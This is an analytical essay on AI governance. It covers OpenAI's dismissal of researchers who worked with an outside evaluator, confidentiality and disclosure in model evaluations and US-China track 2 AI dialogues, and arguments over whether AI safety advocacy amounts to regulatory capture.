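On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks the company began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

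The two sides agree on little else:

- OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies" more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies that it fired them for raising concerns. In a statement reported by the Associated Press (2026), it called the matter a "breach of trust".
- The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job, and that it put nothing in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.
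- Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.
- OpenAI says that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.
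- Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information and says he never shares such information with reporters.

Nobody has shown publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policy they broke. Nor has anyone shown that the leak to The Information came through them or Greenblatt. OpenAI may be unable to describe a secret in public without revealing it, but it could still give the researchers written reasons in private.

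METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It has a stake in the dispute because it needs OpenAI's cooperation and has since hired Greenblatt. METR and Redwood said they take confidentiality seriously.

The dismissals could affect evaluations whichever side is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. Even an evaluator with a contractual right to interview staff may learn little if the staff think they could be fired for answering honestly. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included supporting open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders.

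### Putting authorised channels in writing

Korbak wants companies to make clear rules about how staff may interact with auditors. Such rules would protect the company as well, because an employee who knows exactly what is forbidden has less excuse for doing it. A developer could give its staff and the evaluator a page like this before an investigation starts:

> You may answer any question from the evaluator about the incident, even if nobody has approved it in advance. Do not describe the model's architecture. Send written messages through the shared channel, which keeps a copy, and do not use Signal. The evaluator may interview you in private, and we will not ask what you said. If you are unsure, ask the named contact, who will reply within one working day. We will not punish anyone who follows these rules in good faith.

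If employees may share only what someone has already approved, the evaluator will get answers only to questions the developer expected. Anthropic's instruction to share information with METR, except for certain categories, is closer to a good approach.

The rule about keeping messages protects both sides. Disappearing messages are safer if somebody steals a phone, but they destroy evidence that could clear an employee of leaking. If a full record had existed, OpenAI and the three researchers could at least have asked a neutral person to read it.

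Written rules would not have settled everything in this case. OpenAI says its policies were already clear, and rules can't show who spoke to a journalist. A company can also write rules so narrow that they prevent any useful conversation. Evaluators should therefore publish the rules with their reports, so readers know what employees were free to tell the evaluators.

### Whether confidentiality turns evaluators into endorsers

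Some critics think that evaluators who accept secrecy end up endorsing the companies they examine without meaning to. The public hears that independent experts have examined a company and assumes they would speak up if they found anything serious. If the company can stop them from publishing bad findings, their silence reassures people even when they are privately alarmed.

This was a fair criticism of the early arrangements. METR could not have published an alarming finding about GPT-4 or Claude. It also asked people not to call its work an audit, which suggests that some were already doing so.

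The view that evaluators working under confidentiality terms are just endorsers is less convincing when applied to METR's recent work. The report on Hugging Face contributed to a national panic about AI safety, which OpenAI can hardly have wanted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) used some non-public evidence and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

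Even if every published report is honest, the reports together can give too favorable a picture when developers can block publication. Suppose evaluators carry out ten assessments and find serious problems in three, and developers block two of those three reports. Readers see eight reports, one of which describes serious problems, and conclude that about 12% of assessments find such problems, when the true figure is 30%.

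A public register could correct much of this. If evaluators had to list each assessment when it began, readers in this example would know that two reports were missing and that between one and three of the ten assessments had found serious problems. For an unreleased model, the register would need to show only the developer's name and a date. Naming the developer would still conflict with METR's practice of keeping the developer's identity secret during an evaluation, so the entry might have to stay sealed for a few months. The register would also end silent withdrawals, and some developers might then refuse to take part.

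A register would not help with a report like METR's of 5 November, because most of the best evidence behind its public conclusions is private. METR did not endorse Anthropic by publishing the report, but readers have to take METR's reading of that evidence largely on trust. How much they should trust METR depends partly on its record and partly on its ties to Anthropic, which now include six desks in the company's offices.

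## Discretion in diplomatic meetings

When experts meet privately to discuss what governments should do about AI, the rules of the meeting often keep their names secret. Readers then can't look up the experts' ties to AI developers, the way they can look up METR's ties to Anthropic if they wonder whether it judged the company fairly.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort meetings into tracks. In track 1, officials speak for their governments, as American and Chinese officials did when they discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. In track 2, experts from different countries meet without official standing. They may know officials well, but they speak for themselves, as Guest, Aird and Heide explain in *International AI safety dialogues* (2023).

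Track 1.5 meetings bring together officials and outside experts. About 40 people attended one in Beijing in August 2026 and discussed AI and trade, according to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

The closed meeting that the researcher in the opening example attends on Friday is a track 2 dialogue. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the Beijing organisation Concordia AI counts 12 such dialogues on AI between China and the West.

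Governments sometimes use track 2 meetings to try out ideas. After China cut off military talks with the United States in 2022, American officials used these meetings to suggest how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics, and then took the ideas into official negotiations. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, described this in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). An expert with no official post can therefore influence policy at such a meeting, and a developer that pays her can influence it through her.

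### What the Chatham House Rule covers

Guest and colleagues recommend that expert meetings on AI safety follow the Chatham House Rule, which the London think tank Chatham House created in 1927. Under the published wording, participants are "free to use the information received" but may not reveal who spoke, who else attended or which organisations any of them belong to.

The researcher could therefore write on Saturday that somebody had proposed joint tests of AI agents, but not that the proposal came from a professor at a particular university or an adviser to a particular developer.

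Organisers interpret the Chatham House Rule in different ways. The Ammonia Energy Association's conference handout *Chatham House Rule* (2024) lets organisers name speakers when they advertise a meeting but forbids circulating the list of participants outside it. It also warns against identifying a speaker implicitly. ICDS's *The Chatham House Rule* is stricter, because participants may not even reveal that they learned something at the meeting.

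Chatham House's *Code of conduct* advises organisers to record in writing that the rule applies, and to read it out or send it to everyone in advance. Chatham House can expel members who break the rule at its own events, but it takes no responsibility for breaches elsewhere. At a track 2 meeting in Singapore, the main penalty for a breach would probably be losing future invitations.

The rule protects only one of three things that a meeting might keep secret.

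| Secret | What outsiders can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who said what (non-attribution) | The ideas, but not whose they were | A meeting under the Chatham House Rule |
| What people said (confidential content) | That the meeting happened, and perhaps who attended | The official Geneva talks of May 2024 |
| The meeting itself | Nothing, unless somebody reveals it | The unofficial Geneva talks of 2023 |

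After the official talks in 2024, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) described the discussion in general terms, as "candid and constructive", but it listed the agencies on both sides, so a legislator could tell which departments to question.

### Why negotiators want privacy

People at a private meeting can explore a concession without committing to it. For example, a Chinese expert might ask what the United States would offer in return for inspections of large AI projects. In public, the same question could look like an offer, and the Chinese government might have to disown it.

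Privacy also lets people disagree with their own side. Chatham House's code notes that loyalty to a government, a party or an employer can stop people from speaking freely. The rule is therefore meant to help people such as an adviser to a developer. If nobody can quote her, she can admit that her client's safety plan is weak without losing her retainer.

A third reason is to avoid posturing. The political scientist David Stasavage analysed this in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?*, a 2004 article in *International Organization*. In his model, the public relies on a representative to bargain for it but can't be sure she shares its aims. If the talks are open, she has a reason to show her loyalty by demanding more than she thinks wise, which makes the talks more likely to fail. If they are private, she gains nothing from this display, so she can accept a sensible compromise.

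But a representative who secretly favours somebody else can give way behind closed doors, and her public may never find out. People have the same worry about an adviser with a client. Stasavage argues mainly from a formal model, so he explains why privacy might help or harm but not how often it does either.

Recent diplomacy fits the model fairly well. Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that the two governments were discussing limits on AI in September 2026 while President Trump publicly rejected such limits. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, told NPR that people at several track 2 meetings that summer had spoken more candidly because they did not need to reach a public consensus.

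Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, says years of quiet track 2 talks made possible a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan took part in such talks and may overrate them, but Beran's account of the military talks describes a plausible way for ideas to move from experts to officials.

Closed meetings can also fail to make progress. The official talks of 2024 were closed, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that they had failed to deliver anything meaningful. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes that earlier talks between the two countries turned into "energetic airings of grievances". Officials at a closed meeting still report to their superiors, and may posture for those superiors instead of for the public.

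### The Pugwash conferences

The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences on nuclear arms control, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. According to the histories that Guest and colleagues cite, the organisers considered it essential that outsiders not learn who had said what. Participants were supposed to meet as scientists and set national loyalties aside. They did not fully manage this, but the ideal seems to have helped them stay on good terms when relations between their governments were bad. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

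The Pugwash conferences were confidential, but their funding still drew suspicion. Much of it came from the businessman Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism, and Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States as a result. The Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. Other critics thought Pugwash was too anti-communist. The organisers could disclose their main donor while keeping physicists' remarks secret, but a less controversial donor might have done more for their reputation.

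Scientists have also succeeded with more openness. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of a new way of combining DNA. Journalists attended, and the main organiser, Paul Berg, thought their presence made the recommendations more legitimate. The scientists' task was easier in one respect, because they were not trying to find out what rival governments would concede.

### The Geneva talks and the scientists' statements

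In January 2024 the *Financial Times* revealed that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua University and Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a conflict mediation group, led the talks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. DailyAI reported that the large Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and that Google DeepMind was briefed but did not attend either.

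Participants said they had discussed the technology's risks and encouraged investment in safety research. Governments knew about the meetings, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, so the companies were not hiding them from their own officials.

However, the public did not know about the meetings for months. Participants could see that the companies' staff had an interest in how governments regulated AI, but someone who later heard one of their ideas from a Chinese academic or an American official might not have known that it came from a developer. The organisers could have announced the meetings, the companies and the agenda without revealing what anyone said.

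The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more open. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes meetings of Chinese and Western scientists in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, the latest in July 2025. Each meeting produced a public statement. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* gives the names and posts of the signatories, who include the prize-winning computer scientists Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

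These statements may influence government policy. Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that many governments, including China's, had used them in forming policy. He made the claim in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an announcement of the Venice meeting, which gave him good reason to be generous about the statements' influence.

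A signature shows that someone accepted the final text, but not who proposed a clause or who had an objection removed. A list of university posts does not show whether a professor advises a developer or owns its shares. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) could add a short declaration of interests beside each name without revealing anything about the discussion, because the signatories have already made their participation public.

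Some of the dialogues' funding is public. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. The Safe AI Forum, which organises them, began as a project of the nonprofit FAR.AI and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

FAR.AI now says in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* that its work includes consulting for frontier developers, advising governments and convening decision-makers. An organisation that does all three could have an institutional conflict of interest when it chooses whom to invite or what to discuss. The separation removes much of that concern for IDAIS, but not for other meetings FAR.AI convenes.

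### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

In early September 2026, Reuters reported that the US and Chinese governments were preparing for talks on AI in the middle of the month, but a US Treasury spokesperson said no meeting was planned. One of Reuters' sources said Washington had suggested asking American and Chinese developers to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks (*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, The Korea Times, 2026). Roytburg reported that the first dialogue had taken place by 24 September.

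The governments then announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue", according to texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

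When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, while the United States had not yet published its own, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a CNBC interview that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His interview is a less reliable record of the agreement than a text approved by both governments would be.

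Unofficial, or "track 2", meetings accompany these talks. Beran, the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, said the committee's next one would build on whatever the two presidents said about AI. If experts there discuss whether developers should police themselves, anyone who advises a developer will be discussing a rule that would apply to their own client.

### When anonymity hides a client

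Suppose 20 experts attend a diplomatic meeting under the Chatham House Rule. Eleven think developers should police themselves and nine want compulsory inspections. The organisers report in a published summary that a majority favoured self-policing.

Suppose a summary of a meeting accurately reports that 11 of the 20 experts present favour self-policing by AI developers, but five of those 11 advise developers. Of the other 15 experts, nine oppose self-policing and six favour it, so a legislator who relies on the summary will misunderstand what experts without a stake believe. A participant who knows about the five cannot correct the legislator by naming them or their clients.

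The five may be sincere, but the legislator still needs to know that they have a stake. If one of them had argued for inspections against her client's wishes, the legislator would probably want to give her opinion extra weight, and the rule prevents that too.

Guest and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality can seriously harm accountability. They think its benefits outweigh this harm at expert meetings, but perhaps not at meetings between governments. They also suggest publishing the names of only those participants for whom publicity does more good than harm. This would draw attention to a meeting but would be a poor way to reveal conflicts of interest, because advisers with embarrassing clients have the most reason to stay off the list.

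### Declaring interests inside the room

Under a better arrangement, participants would know about one another's conflicts of interest, but the public would not. Each participant would send the convener a written list of her ties to developers and governments, and the convener would circulate the lists in confidence before the meeting. Experiments on disclosure suggest that people resist biased advice better when they learn of a conflict from somebody other than the adviser. When the discussion reached a proposal that affected a participant's client, the chair would remind the others of the connection.

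The convener would publish the date, the agenda, the funders and the amounts they gave, along with its own ties to developers. It would also publish how many participants had such ties, without naming any participant or reporting any remarks. In the example, the convener would report in the summary that five of the 20 participants advised developers.

Much of this is possible, since the hosts of the Beijing meeting in August let state media report the date, theme, approximate attendance and a few names. But that meeting was partly a public show of goodwill, and the hosts of a more delicate one might need to wait several months before publishing anything.

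The convener could reveal how individual experts voted by publishing vote counts. If it reported that 11 of the 20 experts favoured self-policing, including six of the 15 without ties to developers, anyone could work out that all five advisers had favoured it. A journalist who knew who the five were would then know how each had voted. It would be safer to publish how many people had ties and describe the disagreement without counting votes.

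The arrangement does not work in a very small meeting. If only one of six participants advises a developer, publishing that fact may identify her. The convener could tell the participants and leave the number out of the public summary, but then outsiders would be no better informed than before.

Some advisers' contracts forbid them to name a client. Such an adviser could declare that she works for a developer she can't identify, which is vague but still useful. If she can't reveal even that, she should not take part in discussions that affect the client.

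The hardest case is a participant whom disclosure could endanger. Suppose a scientist has unpaid ties to a foreign safety group, his government might punish him for them, and a colleague from a state institute is at the meeting. Declaring the ties to everyone could put him at risk, and even publishing the meeting's date and city might help somebody trace his travel. He should not rely on the Chatham House Rule for his safety, because Guest and colleagues doubt that organisers could keep governments from learning who attends.

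The convener could keep his declaration private and ask him to stay out of drafting any recommendation that affects the group. Others would then have to trust the convener's judgement, which is one more reason to publish who funds the convener. This exception should cover a real risk of punishment or violence, but not the risk of bad publicity about an adviser's client.

Official talks need a different safeguard, because a government that won't admit a meeting is planned is unlikely to publish its agenda. Negotiators sometimes have good reasons for this secrecy. The government can still require the outside experts who brief its delegation to declare their interests to an ethics official, and tell a legislative committee in confidence that it has done so.

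### What the researcher may tell her client

After the meeting, the researcher's client will probably ask how it went. A specialist from a rival country might have told the group that his government was asking for four inspections of large AI projects a year but would accept ten.

The Chatham House Rule alone might not stop her from repeating this, because she is free to use the information and could leave out the specialist's name. But if he was the only person there likely to know his government's position, repeating it would reveal him as the source.

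She should keep the figure to herself even if nobody could identify the specialist who shared it. Once the other government learned that he would accept ten inspections, it would have little reason to settle for fewer. The company she advises could also gain by lobbying against an agreement before its competitors knew that one was possible, or by preparing for inspections early. The specialist shared the figure to help the two countries reach an agreement, not to give one company an advantage. If he found out that she had passed it on, he and others would probably say much less next time.

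She may tell the client that experts from both countries seemed more worried about cyberattacks than they had been a year earlier. That impression came from several people and reveals nobody's bargaining position. Track 2 meetings are supposed to spread this kind of understanding. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told NPR that they provide "a sort of road map" of each side's views and likely reactions.

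The difference is not always so clear. If she tells the client, "I would start preparing for ten inspections a year," she has passed on the figure in the form of advice. She can ask herself whether she would say the same thing to the client's competitors, and whether she would say it with the specialist listening. If the answer to either is no, she should leave it out.

Governments can misuse the same information. Former officials argue that AI talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Officials who brief an expert before a track 2 meeting may hope for a report afterwards, and the other participants should know if she has promised one.

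Before she travels, she can tell the client that she will share only her general impressions of the meeting and any published summary, and have this written into her contract. She should also refuse to let the client pay for her time there, because a company that pays for her to attend will expect to hear what happened.

An adviser's promise of confidentiality needs one exception. If someone at the meeting describes a dangerous flaw in her client's model, the client may need to know at once. She should ask the speaker, through the convener if necessary, for permission to pass on the technical details without saying where they came from. If the speaker refuses, she will have to choose between her promise and her duty to warn. She can make this conflict less likely by asking the convener to agree on an emergency procedure before anyone speaks.

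## Whether AI safety advocacy serves regulatory capture

Some critics say that AI safety advocacy as a whole serves the largest developers by leading to rules that protect them from competition. Declaring conflicts of interest would not address this criticism. A declaration lets a legislator discount advice from someone who works for a developer, but an advocate with no clients, shares or friends in the industry could still be helping to produce such rules.

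### What counts as capture

In his classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). He thought established firms welcome licences and similar requirements because these keep out new competitors.

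Later scholars found this too sweeping. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) reserve the word "capture" for regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in The New Rambler, explains that they wanted a precise definition because most people who allege capture make no serious attempt to show what caused it.

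Under their definition, anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest is in the case at hand, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's own actions plausibly caused the move. An industry's support for a rule is not enough to show capture, because the public may benefit too. For example, airlines and passengers both gain from safety rules that make people willing to fly.

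The public interest is the hardest part to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the statutes that legislators have passed and courts have upheld. He also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. Looking to statutes works well for an old agency with a clear legal mandate, but less well for AI, where the debate is mostly about which statutes to pass.

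The law professor James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for officials adopting, without being paid to, the views of people they admire, know socially or regard as members of their own group. He found it among the regulators of American banks before the 2008 crisis. Something similar could happen to a legislator relying on safety experts who spend much of their time with developers' staff.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained how sincere campaigners can help people they disapprove of. Baptists in the American South supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison does not imply that the advocates are lying or even that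 they know who profits. It also does not show that the rules they want are bad, since a law can help bootleggers and still do some good.

### What policy experts said about industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They approached nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

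Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews. It means shaping officials' views of which problems matter and which remedies are reasonable, for example by telling them that regulation would let China win an AI race. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and companies' control of information that officials lack in 9. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were an important channel of influence at the time.

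Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The other thought developers did not yet have this aim because they had not commercialised their products. That reason is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public.

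A former congressional staffer said that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend nothing extra while their competitors have to catch up. Another expert thought that some companies genuinely supported regulation but that more self-interested ones could co-opt it.

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. Their sample was small and not random. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it works. The study also left out interest groups other than companies, so it is poor evidence about what safety advocates achieve.

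The researchers worked at RAND, whose chief executive had stepped down as an Anthropic trustee weeks before the interviews began. Nothing suggests that this connection affected the findings, which are mostly unflattering to developers.

### When safety tests take the place of law

Safety work could also serve developers by keeping rules weak, which is the outcome the experts fear. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety techniques to head off binding rules. They build on legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that a company can use technology to reduce what the law costs it.

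Their best example is the testing of AI models. Developers describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, but describe the science of testing as too immature for strict laws. In his response to SB 1047, the California safety bill, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that the science was "nascent" and that officials should help develop it.

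These claims can both be true, because a test may be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too unreliable for a court to use in setting a fine. Together, though, they favour voluntary rules until the science matures, so a company that makes both claims should say what would count as mature. Yew and Judge show how the argument could delay a law, but they do not show how often it has, and they do not argue that the tests are useless.

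*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, at 15%. Both are arguments against rules, which fits poorly with the view that capture in AI works mainly through fear of the technology.

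The counts depend heavily on which articles the team read. The team took 25 from its own members' collection and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage between late 2023 and early 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but 3% of the second. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and many of their instances, such as exaggerating what a product can do, may not have changed any policy.

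*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from US agencies. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Companies trying to overwhelm officials with technical material would be expected to cite more of it, so this counts against the idea that they control what officials know through public comments alone. However, companies that can meet officials privately have less need to cite evidence in public comments.

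### The accusation as an argument

The charge against safety advocates is clearer when set out in steps:

1. The largest developers gain from safety rules that their rivals cannot afford or cannot meet.
2. AI safety advocates make such rules more likely.
3. Those rules depart from the public interest.

None of this requires the advocates to be dishonest or paid. But it still doesn't quite establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, which also requires the developers to have worked for the rules. If advocates won a law that developers had fought, that would not be capture, even if the law happened to hurt the developers' rivals.

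### Which companies can afford the rules

Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year in audits and paperwork, whatever its size.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | Nothing |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $70 billion | About 0.007% | About 0.007% |

Without an exemption, the law costs the smallest firm 700 times as large a share of its revenue as it costs the largest. If the smallest firm has a 10% profit margin, that cost is half its profit. The critics are right about a law like this, because the largest firm would hardly notice the cost and might think it worth paying if it drove a competitor out of business.

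An exemption for firms below $500 million in revenue, like the one in Illinois's SB 315, reverses the burden, so the small firm pays nothing and the large one pays $5 million. The exemption doesn't remove every disadvantage for small firms. A firm that triples its revenue each year from $100 million will pass the threshold in its second year, and banks and hospitals might insist on an audit from every supplier, including exempt ones.

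Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a regulatory threshold based on a model's characteristics will cover smaller and smaller firms as the technology advances. A revenue threshold avoids most of this problem, because a drop in the cost of building powerful models does not by itself raise a small firm's revenue.

At the frontier, compliance is a minor expense anyway. If training a model costs $1 billion, the $5 million adds 0.5%.

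Rules that some rivals could not meet at any price are a more serious concern. Anybody can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Ball notes that the developers of these models often cannot monitor how people use them, and that someone who has the model can remove its safeguards. A rule requiring every developer to monitor its users would cost OpenAI or Anthropic little, because their customers reach the models through the companies' own services, but it could amount to a ban on open-weight competitors.

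OpenAI and Anthropic have a strong commercial interest in such rules. A Mozilla report estimated that the leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight competitors, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware also reported that the two companies had been warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of their appeals to slow down "very suspicious", though she also thought their worries about safety were real.

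The main objection to this part of the accusation is that developers have spent years fighting binding rules. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that large parts of the industry fought hard against SB 1047, although the bill applied only to the largest companies and a narrow class of models. Yew and Judge report that Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to suppress open competitors. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private.

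This is good evidence that developers as a group do not want strict rules, but some may still want particular ones. In 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047. A company could take both positions out of self-interest, because a licence keeps competitors out and a law like SB 1047 might make it pay for the harm it causes. It could also take them because it sincerely believed that the federal government was better placed than California to regulate AI, as OpenAI said it did.

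### What safety advocates add

Safety advocates influence legislation. For example, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, but that bill targeted the developers with the most money. Advocates have made safety rules in general more likely, but there is much less evidence that they have made rules that ruin small firms more likely.

Open-weight models are again the exception. Some advocates want to restrict the release of the most capable ones, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Such a restriction would help developers of closed models, whatever the advocates intended.

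Dickinson offers a more general reason for suspicion. A few large companies gain or lose a great deal from the details of a technology law, while each member of the public gains or loses very little, so the companies work harder to shape the law. On this view, advocates may persuade a legislature to act, and lobbyists may then rewrite their bill. The advocates could share responsibility for a law that looks little like the one they proposed.

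But Dickinson's argument would count against almost any new law on technology. He draws much of his evidence from reactions to older inventions, such as the printing press and the elevator, and would rather rely on general laws about fraud, contracts and injury. Those laws mostly offer a remedy after someone has been harmed, which is a serious weakness if the harm could be the catastrophe that the advocates worry about.

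### Whether the rules would serve the public

If advanced AI could kill many people, a rule that made this less likely could serve the public even if it also made OpenAI richer. Whether the accusation of regulatory capture is right therefore depends partly on how dangerous AI is, which cannot be determined from any theory of capture.

Many people without a developer's interests share the concern about AI's dangers. In a survey led by the researcher Katja Grace, roughly half of the AI researchers who responded, most of them academics, saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and has warned of the danger ever since. Yoshua Bengio, who works at a university, also warns of it. In September 2026 the engineer Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and called for a pause in development, which someone protecting the company's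 market share would be unlikely to do.

Independence is a matter of degree, however. One of Wei's interviewees described asking a group of researchers at an academic conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and learning that a large percentage had.

Agreement about the danger also does not show that a given rule would reduce it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety standards that apply only to the second company can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and performance. The model shows only what could happen, but it is a reason to be wary when developers suggest regulating particular uses of AI instead of the general systems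 they build, as Wei and colleagues report that companies have done.

The dates of company leaders' early warnings make it hard to believe some critics' stronger claim that these leaders invented the danger for commercial reasons. Amodei was discussing the risk of extinction in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Altman wrote about the danger and asked for government regulation in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI.

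Still, a person can form a belief honestly and later find it profitable. Although these early statements show that the leaders' fears came before their companies, they do not show that the leaders can judge fairly which remedies the public needs, now that some of those remedies would cost them billions. Loke's description of the companies seems about right: "they have some safety concerns, they have some commercial anxiety".

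### Choosing the form of oversight

A milder charge is that developers accept oversight but choose its form. Conrad Stosz made this complaint, noting that the companies planned to pick their own evaluators. In comments to Tom's Hardware, Max von Thun warned against letting them "basically form a safety cartel".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who takes the danger seriously, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" instead of using it. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction was again drawing attention away from present harms such as the use of AI in war. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

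This charge fits the evidence better than the claim that developers want to burden small rivals with paperwork. It does not require anyone to be insincere, and agenda-setting was the channel Wei's experts mentioned most. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October 2026, for example, the company decided which evaluators got which level of access and kept a right to redact what they wrote.

Safety advocates contribute to regulatory capture when they work inside a developer, because legislators may see a respected evaluator there and conclude that safety is being handled well. Yew and Judge compare evaluators to the credit rating agencies that took money from banks to rate the banks' own bonds. The comparison is unfair to METR, which takes no fees from developers, though its need for access gives it a similar reason to keep them happy.

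Evaluators can reasonably reply that if they refused to work with developers until a law required it, fewer outsiders would be testing these systems now, and legislators would have fewer proven methods to write into law. Wei and colleagues also accept that self-regulation can often be beneficial. But participants in voluntary schemes could do more to stop those schemes from displacing laws. For example, an evaluator could state in each report that its work is no substitute for a legal requirement, and a developer could name a binding rule it would support now.

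### California's bills and the White House accord

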